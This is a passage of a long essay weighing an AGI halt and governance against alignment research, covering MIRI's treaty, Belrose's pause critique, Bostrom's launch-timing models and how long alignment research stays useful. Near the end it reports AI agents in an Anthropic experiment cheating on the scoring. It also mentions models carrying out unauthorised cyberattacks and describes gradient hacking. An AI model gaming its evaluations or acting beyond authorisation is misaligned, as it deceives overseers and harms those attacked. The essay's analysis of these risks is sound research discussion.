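In Soares's simplified model, alignment takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it. If somebody can build AGI in 10 years, researchers will run out of time with at least 15 years of work left. A halt to AGI development of that length would give them the time they need, provided they keep working during it. One reader of Bourgon's post put the argument this way: "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." Someone who accepts Soares's numbers therefore has good reason to spend the next dollar on bringing about a halt rather than on hiring more researchers.

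Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to be global. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer a common complaint. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they expect that rushing to build such minds would kill everyone, including the people the rush was supposed to help. They therefore reject the idea that the choice is now or never.

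MIRI's governance researchers have drafted a treaty to show what a halt might involve. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The drafters believe this would be enough if states adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist.

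In June 2024 the forum writer sammyboiz asked effective altruists to make a similar shift. People can support that shift without sharing MIRI's pessimism about research. If competing companies won't adopt a safeguard because it would slow them down, a law requiring it may do more good than a better safeguard.

Another reader of Bourgon's post thought the new strategy would do harm, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, and a public debate whose host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, came out in favour of a treaty banning superintelligence. These show that MIRI has found an audience, but not that it has influence over a government.

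### Problems that alignment would leave behind

Even if researchers solved alignment in time, other dangers would remain. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, lists several. People might use an obedient AI to do harm, or gradually lose their influence over society. They might also mistreat animals or AI systems that can suffer, or act on mistaken moral views in ways they could never undo.

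The essay's author expects little progress on these problems within ten years, because some comparable philosophical questions have seen very little progress in 300 years. Getting even one of the problems wrong could be catastrophic. If there were five, and research had an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each, the chance of solving them all would be about 3 per cent.

The author therefore prefers a pause in AI development to more research on each problem. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they mostly ignore the other problems. The author also considers a plan in which people build human-level AI, ask it for help and stop before superintelligence. That plan also needs a pause, at exactly the right moment, so somebody would have to prepare for it now.

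Yet a pause might not help much. As the author admits, most people don't care about AI welfare or wild animals, and an aligned superintelligence might handle such questions better than they would. One commenter argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the other problems itself, which makes alignment the most important one. The author replied that people use "alignment" to mean either building an AI that works out what is ethical and does it, or building one that does what people want. According to the author, almost all researchers are working on the second, so their success would not settle the ethical questions.

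Another commenter pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, but none had. Nobody has tried research on anything like that scale, though the author may be right that it will fail.

### If AGI is further off

People who put governance first usually expect AGI soon. The essay on post-alignment problems limits its claim to a world where AI transforms society within the next decade. One supporter of MIRI's new strategy feared extinction within 5 to 20 years and called this an emergency.

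Suppose AGI in Soares's example is 30 years away instead of 10. The 25-year alignment project could then finish without a halt, as long as researchers start within five years. On these numbers, the longer timeline turns an argument for governance first into one for starting alignment research now. But if alignment takes 100 years, the longer timeline only shortens the necessary halt from 90 years to 70.

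People who put governance first only because alignment is running late should change their minds if they come to expect AGI much later. Bourgon argued largely on these grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares would be harder to persuade. According to a footnote in MIRI's update, quoted by one reader, both men think that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather find ways to enhance human minds, perhaps by copying brains into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. A commenter guessed that breeding much smarter people by selecting embryos would take a century or two. If nothing faster works, twenty more years before AGI would make little difference to their position.

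MIRI's (2026) summary of the treaty gives no date for the danger. It predicts catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods", so a long wait would help only if the methods changed. People who worry mainly that companies will ignore safety findings also have little reason to change their minds if AGI seems further off, since companies could race as recklessly in 2045 as they do today.

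A longer timeline would also give governments more time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and they may well need it. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly. The United States, Israel, Russia and other arms producers objected, and the convention's rules require every member to agree. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that delegates settled for two more years of work on proposals, which might not be binding.

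But governments may not use the extra time. Much of the current political interest comes from rapid progress. ChatGPT gave MIRI its hope, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll at the November 2026 congressional elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. If progress stalled, voters would probably lose interest. However, governments might find it easier to ban something that no company was close to building, because no country would be giving up a lead. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

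Enforcement may also get harder. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. A December 2025 post from MIRI's governance team suggested that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability might be falling by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take fewer than 2 × 10²³ a year later, and a fixed cap on training operations would soon be useless. This is one reason to restrict research as well as large training runs. A long timeline makes enforcement easier only if these savings slow down too.

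Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could therefore reasonably put less effort into demanding an immediate halt and more into developing verification methods, drafting model laws and training inspectors. This work would still be useful if the public lost interest for ten years. The drawback is that campaigners may never again have as much public concern to draw on as now.

### Would a pause backfire?

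In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Like Hanson, she thought people would learn little during a pause, because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on the models that existed when it began. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in her view, achieved very little.

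She also feared what would happen when the pause ended. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If this continued through a ten-year pause on training stronger models, developers would resume with 16 times as much computing power per dollar. Their models might then improve too suddenly for anyone to test them along the way. By then, some research would also have moved to secret projects or to countries with looser rules.

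MIRI's draft treaty addresses part of this. Belrose thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, so she assumed that a real one would cover only some countries. The treaty aims to include both leading powers. Governments that tracked every AI chip could also limit how quickly developers returned to large training runs, but only if they ended the halt on purpose. If the treaty collapsed, developers could use all the new chips at once, so a halt that failed after ten years might leave people in more danger than no halt at all.

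Belrose's argument about testing has weakened in one respect, because researchers limited to the models of 2026 would have far better systems to study than GPT-4, the leading model when she wrote. Her optimism also looks less justified now. She thought developers could already align models like GPT-4 fairly well, but AP reports that more recent models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Belrose also shares Hanson's worry about enforcement, and fears that whoever enforced a worldwide halt could become a permanent tyranny. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to be permanent, but their wishes would not bind the officials in charge. MIRI would keep it until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed", a standard that an inspector could hardly apply. Some supporters want the halt to last indefinitely.

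The less computing power a dangerous model needs, the more intrusive enforcement has to be. Inspectors can leave ordinary people alone while training takes an enormous data centre, but they would have to watch a great many people if a few computers in a basement were enough. Because the computing power needed falls over time, the risk of tyranny grows the longer a halt lasts, which gives the halt's supporters a reason to want alignment research to go quickly.

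Many sceptics expect China to refuse a halt or cheat on one. MIRI has responded by collecting statements going back to 2017 in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures express interest in governing AI internationally. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

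For now, then, Washington is refusing more openly, but this doesn't show that China would accept a halt. Xi asked for coordination on safety, which is much less demanding, and his government might support a treaty in public while funding a secret project. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are hopeful about detection, arguing that governments can constrain how developers build and release advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. Nobody has yet tried this approach on a state determined to cheat.

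Even if a pause is workable, it might not be the best thing to campaign for. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding says he doesn't oppose such campaigns, but he finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall. His main concern is extreme suffering, and he points out that people who kept control of AI might also use it to do terrible things. He would rather work directly on preventing the worst outcomes.

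### How close a binding regime is

No law or treaty in force in early December 2026 could hold AGI back worldwide. The European Union has some of the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that make general-purpose models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A company might delay a European release as a result, but the Commission cannot stop an American or Chinese company from building AGI at home and using it there.

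California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws may give officials earlier warning, but they do not create a general power to halt development. Congress could also weaken them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. For now, states may well act faster than Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and that many candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance.

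Federal policy is mostly voluntary. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. An executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The same article describes a bill that could delay AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop companies from training or modifying any model above 10²⁵ operations until the department had staff and safety rules. The department's head would adjust that threshold every year, which might account for more efficient training. The act would also ban superintelligence, and people who recklessly broke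 some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. However, the law would not apply to foreign companies working abroad.

Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Supporters will then have to start again, but with more allies. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favor, a ban would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The SAFE AI Act would face the same veto.

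Some binding measures may already slow particular developers. The US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such rules can hold back Chinese companies without slowing American ones, and they may make a treaty harder to negotiate. In November, American voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These could delay some projects, but companies can build elsewhere.

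International talks have produced promises so far. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After their November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits what a company may build. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

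France took a broader approach with the Paris Call, a declaration from November 2026 whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers promised to let independent experts evaluate their models and to create ways to shut them down (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

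In a later message to a summit in Barbados, President Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they could sell in a country's market. If large economies did this, companies would have a commercial reason to take the promises seriously. At the same summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to begin discussing a shared framework for AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying that the aim was not to stop innovation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* adds that he wants the framework by next year. Such a framework could help countries agree on tests and report incidents, but it would not halt anything.

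Unless Trump changes his mind or Congress overrides his veto, the United States is unlikely to adopt a binding halt before his term ends in January 2029. Anyone who expects AGI by then would have to rely on something other than an American law or treaty. Someone who expects it in 2045 has five presidential elections before then, and any of them might bring in a president who wants a halt or one who repeals it.

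## The case for reaching aligned AGI soon, and what weakens it

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, a great many people who could have been cured would die during a halt long enough for a 25-year alignment project.

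People who want aligned AGI soon don't object to alignment research, which makes a good outcome both more likely and quicker to reach. But some of them would launch AGI while the danger was still substantial, because people who die during a longer wait can't benefit from its results. How much danger they should accept depends on whose lives count.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. For example, if civilisation would last a billion years after surviving the arrival of AGI, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add ten million years on average, while a 20-year delay would take away 20. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would accept the delay.

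If only people now alive count, 20 years is a large part of the time they have left. An EA Forum contributor considered a ten-year pause that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million in all, more than 8 per cent of everyone alive. For the average person, the pause would add about eight times as much risk of death as it removed.

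These numbers favour speed because they are based on the assumption that AGI would have saved all of those people from its first day. They also depend heavily on the starting risk. If the pause cut that risk from 40 per cent to 20, it would be worthwhile even for people who cared only about themselves.

The same contributor argues that the usual case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. If AIs killed everyone, they might go on to build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody behind. If those AIs were conscious and lived well, a strict utilitarian would have to count their well-being. So anyone who says an AI takeover would destroy all the future's value needs a reason to think that AIs would feel nothing, or would pursue worse things than people do. The contributor has seen few such arguments,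 and suspects that most supporters of delay simply want the human species to continue.

One reader replied that our descendants will share far more of our values, through genes and culture, than AIs are likely to. Another readily admitted preferring a human future. Even a strict utilitarian may need little more than doubt about whether AIs would feel anything to share that preference. If there is an even chance that they would feel nothing, the one-point cut in risk is still worth five million years. The cut loses its value only if AIs are likely enough to do better than humans to offset the chance that they feel nothing, and nobody knows whether they are.

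### A bet on a longer life

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease, so the decision is whether to operate and when.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

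(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom told one reader that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

Another reader noticed a footnote in which *x* can stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. In the simple model, a deal that kills 97 per cent of humanity for certain and gives everyone else 1,400 years is worth exactly as much as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Yet most people would find the deal monstrous, and the gamble is arguably even worse, because the deal would leave survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that he was only calculating when life expectancy rises, and had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable.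 He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead.

The exchange shows that average life expectancy can obscure large differences between people. If only 3,000 billionaires received the new treatments, they might live for 1,400 years while the average stayed close to 40.

### Bostrom's waiting times

In a second model, people can wait while researchers make AGI safer. Someone with an average of 40 years left to live has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than the yearly risk of an ordinary death.

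Working through the model, people should launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI, and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this level is about 19 per cent. A world that starts at 20 per cent is almost there already, so it should wait only 8 months. One that starts at 50 per cent needs 9.4 years to get down to the same level.

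Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people care about. The table gives some of his waiting times, all assuming that research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What people care about | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
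| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under the last set of assumptions, people would still launch with an 18 to 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, even though the assumptions give them quite cautious preferences.

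The speed of research matters as much as the starting risk. If researchers halved the risk every year, a starting risk of 20 per cent would justify waiting 2.6 years, by which time it would have fallen to about 3 per cent. If they removed only a hundredth of it each year, it would be better to launch immediately even at a starting risk of 50 per cent, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. Waits are longest when research is slow but still fast enough to justify the delay.

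People can also learn how dangerous a system is before they launch it. Bostrom imagines developers who start with no idea whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five levels in between. They run a test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and launch when the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 per cent to 11.5. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. People do better on his measure in both scenarios, but only if whoever is in charge is willing to act on bad results.

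The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or miserable has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait much longer. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably mean launching sooner.

### Before and after AGI exists

Research may not move at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and Bostrom assumes they cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent a year. Once developers have built an AGI but not yet released it, researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He supposes they cut the risk at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year. After that, they return to their earlier pace for five years and finally slow to 2 per cent a year.

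Suppose AGI is ten years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Someone who puts today's risk at 20 per cent should pause for 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent or more should pause for 1.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The two pauses end exactly when he assumes the first and second bursts of research end, so their lengths depend closely on his guesses about research on a finished AGI, which nobody has yet been able to do.

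Research done before AGI exists can replace part of the pause. For someone who puts the risk at 80 per cent, the best pause would be 6.3 years if AGI were ready today. If AGI were 20 years away, the best pause would be 1.3 years with research progressing at 5 per cent a year, or 3.6 months at 10 per cent. Even if governments can enforce a pause, a few months should be much easier to arrange than six years.

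On this view, a distant AGI is bad because people go on dying while they wait for it. If someone who puts today's risk at 20 per cent could also choose how fast to build AGI, they should skip the ten years and build it at once. They should then launch it 1.3 years later, accepting a risk of roughly 10 per cent instead of 8 to save nine years.

Bostrom does not recommend a policy on this basis. He points out that nobody fully controls the timing, and lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. For instance, a pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to accept a later one. A pause that exempted national security might move the work into military programmes. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to work on safety, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. At present, though, such leads last a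 few months at most.

Bostrom also seems unsure how strongly to put his case. He wrote in the version on his website that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the version he posted to the forum, this only "becomes plausible".

### What the calculation leaves out

Most of the objections concern wishes that are not included in the models. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version, pointed out that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend his narrow standpoint as the correct one. He was working out one part of a more complicated ethics, as he had done from the opposite side in his earlier papers. He also noted that many people who love their children also love their ageing parents, whose interests favour speed.

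Another reader called the standpoint sociopathic, arguing that earlier generations who adopted it would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, so his standpoint was closer to their behavior than one that treats all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but the models depend on not minding whether there are any future people, which is very different from caring less about them.

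In a case that another commenter calculated, even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the wait from months to more than a decade. When the risk starts at 20 per cent, people should wait 8 months and can expect to live another 1,120 years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years and could still expect 1,008. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6.

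People may also reject the bargain itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which Haggstrom concedes might go too far.

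Bostrom partly answers this in a reply to Kulveit. He argues that although a surgical patient makes the final decision, someone else can still work out the odds to help them choose. But each patient decides only about their own surgery, while one company could take the risk of superintelligence for everybody.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. One commenter feared that a few powerful people would align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If an outcome like that is at all likely, launching early becomes less attractive, and a longer life expectancy no longer shows that people are better off.

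If people should wait three years today, they will have a shorter wait when they repeat the calculation next year with the same life expectancy, provided research has progressed. This is because the models fix a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of progress brings the actual risk closer to that level. But if research stopped while people went on expecting results from it, they could wait forever. Bostrom worries about a related danger, that the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay.

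### Waiting when only the outcome matters

Someone with a longer view might care only about whether humanity reaches a good future, not about who is alive to see it. They would leave ordinary deaths out of the calculation and weigh only state risk, such as the chance of a nuclear war in any given year, against the step risk of launching the first superintelligence.

Bostrom mentions a simple rule for this choice, which Binder published in 2021. People should launch when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as a year of background danger lowers it. Let *r* be the remaining risk of the launch, *k* the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and *h* the yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. The chance of reaching a good outcome by launching after *t* years is

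e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*)

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate *h*, while research increases the second at the rate *k* × *r* / (1 − *r*). The best moment to launch is therefore when

*k* × *r* / (1 − *r*) = *h*

The following numbers are only an illustration. The risk of the launch starts at 20 per cent.

| Background hazard per year | Research rate per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
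|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10% | none | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 10% | about 14 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 0.25% | 10% | about 21 years | 2.4% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 20% | about 10.5 years | 2.4% | 93% |

A hazard of 2.5 per cent is also the yearly death rate of someone with 40 years left to live. The first row therefore nearly matches the situation of people who care only about their own survival, which is why Bostrom finds such short waits for them. For people who care about humanity's survival instead, the hazard is much lower, so they should wait far longer, even though the starting risk, the facts and the research are the same.

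In the last row, doubling the speed of research raises the final chance of success as much as halving the background hazard does, and does so in half the time.

Suppose that people in the second row announce a 14-year halt and then stop alignment research. The risk of the launch stays at 20 per cent while the background hazard adds up, so their chance of a good outcome falls to about 74 per cent, from 80 per cent if they had launched on the first day. Even if they only cut the research rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, they would do best not to wait at all. Less urgent benefits can justify a long delay, but only if researchers keep making progress during it.

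The size of the background hazard is hard to judge. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) relies on Toby Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and from climate change at about the same. The estimate for all natural causes is about 1 in 10,000, as is the estimate for natural pandemics. If these were the only other dangers, the best wait in the illustration would be more than 60 years.

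If a future technology such as synthetic biology lets a small group kill nearly everyone, each year without an aligned superintelligence may be far more dangerous than a year is now. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats this as the strongest argument for hurrying. It roughly estimates that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of AI risk, starting from 50 per cent in 2022. On that estimate, delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than one percentage point a year to all other existential risks combined. Both sides of the comparison are guesses, and the research estimate assumes 50 years of steady progress.

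### Ways to make the benefits less urgent

Much of the case for speed would disappear if people could expect to be alive in 50 years regardless of what happened with AI. Some critics therefore want to work directly on helping people live that long, and ask why Bostrom never estimates the chance of achieving it.

One proposal is brain preservation, also called cryonics or biostasis. Long-term memories and personality seem to depend mainly on the pattern of connections between neurons, which survives for a while after the heart stops. Technicians would fix these connections in place with chemicals and cold, and keep the brain until medicine could restore the person. Anyone who expects superintelligence to reverse ageing should probably give this some chance of working too, since repairing or copying a well-preserved brain might be easier.

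Researchers who favour brain preservation have surveyed specialists about it. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave about a 25 per cent chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. Nobody has revived such a patient or read a memory from a preserved brain, though researchers working on reading memories hope to succeed within five years. Both estimates also apply only to good preservation, which someone who dies suddenly and far from help would be unlikely to get.

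Even if the doctors are right, preservation would justify a shorter delay than its supporters might hope. If everybody who died were well preserved and a quarter could later be revived, the effective death rate would fall from 2.5 per cent a year to about 1.9 per cent. In the illustration above, this would lengthen the best wait for people who care about their own survival from zero to a little over two years.

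Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods have been good enough for decades. Yet hardly anyone has signed up. He blames social obstacles and adds that people dislike the prospect of being cut off from everyone they know.

Longevity medicine would be easier to win support for and could make far more difference. If it reduced death rates by nine tenths, the wait in the same illustration would be 21 years. Bostrom gives a similar example in which people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. They could then delay AGI for 50 years with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would involve today. Confidence that the treatment was coming would be enough to make them more patient, even before it was available.

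His formal results are less dramatic. In the scenario where AGI is ten years away and today's risk is 80 per cent, he supposes that death rates drop to their post-AGI level as soon as AGI is available. The best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 10.7 if people discount the future less. It doesn't grow further partly because he assumes safety research slows after the first bursts.

Progress on ageing has been slow, and new treatments need long trials before they reach most of the world. AI that falls well short of AGI might speed up this process. One commenter objected that Bostrom's paper seems to offer a false choice between building superintelligence and having no hope of becoming wiser or more capable. The commenter thinks technology, including AI, could bring very ambitious benefits without the autonomy and generality of AGI. If that is true of medicine, *B*, the yearly value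 of having aligned AGI sooner, is smaller than it looks. Bostrom instead treats the same possibility as a reason to put any pause as late as possible, so that people would already have the best medical AI short of AGI while they waited.

Neither approach would remove every reason to hurry. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill people who had stopped ageing, and Bostrom counts the collapse of civilisation as a serious danger to them even if humanity eventually recovered. People in storage would be even more vulnerable, because they depend on living caretakers.

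## How much early alignment research is still useful when AGI arrives

Bostrom's waiting times assume that each year of research before AGI removes another 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining risk, which is plausible only if the findings stay useful until AGI arrives. If alignment methods go out of date as fast as the models they were designed for, work done in 2026 will contribute almost nothing to the safety of an AGI built in 2046, and people with long timelines should wait, as Hanson advises. If later researchers can build on earlier findings, a long timeline is not a reason to wait.

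If research loses 10 per cent of its usefulness every year, about 12 per cent remains after 20 years, which is close to Ord's guess about specific early research. If it loses 3 per cent a year, 54 per cent remains. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it must differ between kinds of work. The field's history gives some idea of which kinds last, but it probably makes early research look better than it was, because people still discuss the ideas that survived and have forgotten most of the others.

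### Three lines of early work

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short video clips looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to move in ways the program predicted people would choose. Companies later used the same idea to turn language models into helpful assistants. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 2-Chat model on more than 1.4 million human comparisons (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

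Newer methods leave out parts of the original. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, a technique from 2023 that trains a model on the comparisons without the second program. When Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to make a model less power-seeking, 95 per cent of the agents' methods used some form of preference optimisation. But the agents mostly built their training examples from the model's own answers and simple rules, with little use of human judges.

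People disagree about the limits of human feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it fails on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. On those tasks, an AI that learns from approval will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. For example, a person who can recognise a backflip may not notice the flaw in an argument that a superintelligence is safe.

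Interpretability has a similar history. In the late 2010s many researchers searched image-recognition networks for neurons that responded to curves or dogs' heads. A catalogue of those neurons is little help with a language model, but the more general idea that a network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity carried over. In 2024 researchers reported that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Two years later, Chen and colleagues' agents combined edits to that direction with further training to help a model resist jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests.

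That practical use doesn't settle whether interpretability can show that a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues treat measurements of a model's internals as indirect evidence whose relevance someone still has to judge. Safety studies that use the same interpretability technique may also all be wrong for the same reason.

Theorists were working on how to supervise superhuman AI before language models could do much. Three proposals from 2018 are still among the best known. In *debate*, two AIs argue and a person judges. *Iterated amplification* breaks a hard question into easier ones that people can answer with AI help, and *recursive reward modelling* uses AI assistants to help people evaluate other AIs. In 2026 Bowkis and colleagues still discussed all three, but found none of them ready for the hardest parts of alignment research. The proposals depend on one person being able to judge each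 small piece correctly, and they include no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

The theorists' descriptions of problems have remained more useful than their solutions. Bowkis and colleagues still use a 2018 analysis of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. They also cite a 2019 description of "gradient hacking", in which a model would manipulate its own training. Christiano discussed the problem of shared errors in 2020, and it remains unsolved. Researchers today don't have to discover these problems again, but after eight years the theory doesn't seem to have brought a solution much closer.

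### Will AI do most of the research?

These examples may be a poor guide if AI systems soon take over alignment research. Work that takes a person a year in 2026 might then take a few hours, and people with long timelines could save their money until then. Anthropic warned in its filing for a share offering that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as the commentator Zvi reported in his weekly newsletter (*AI #193*, November 2026). The warning was about AI research in general, but Anthropic has also tested how well its models can do alignment research.

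Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

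The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and the runner-up made code results worse. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that when Anthropic tried the winner on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, the gain was only 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic noted that it had tried just one method with one simple test, but also that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

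Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it instructed the strong model to ignore its teacher and pick that answer. Limiting how often the agents could get a score did not help much. Anthropic found that at any practical limit, they used their attempts more carefully but still cheated in the same ways.

### The August 2026 study

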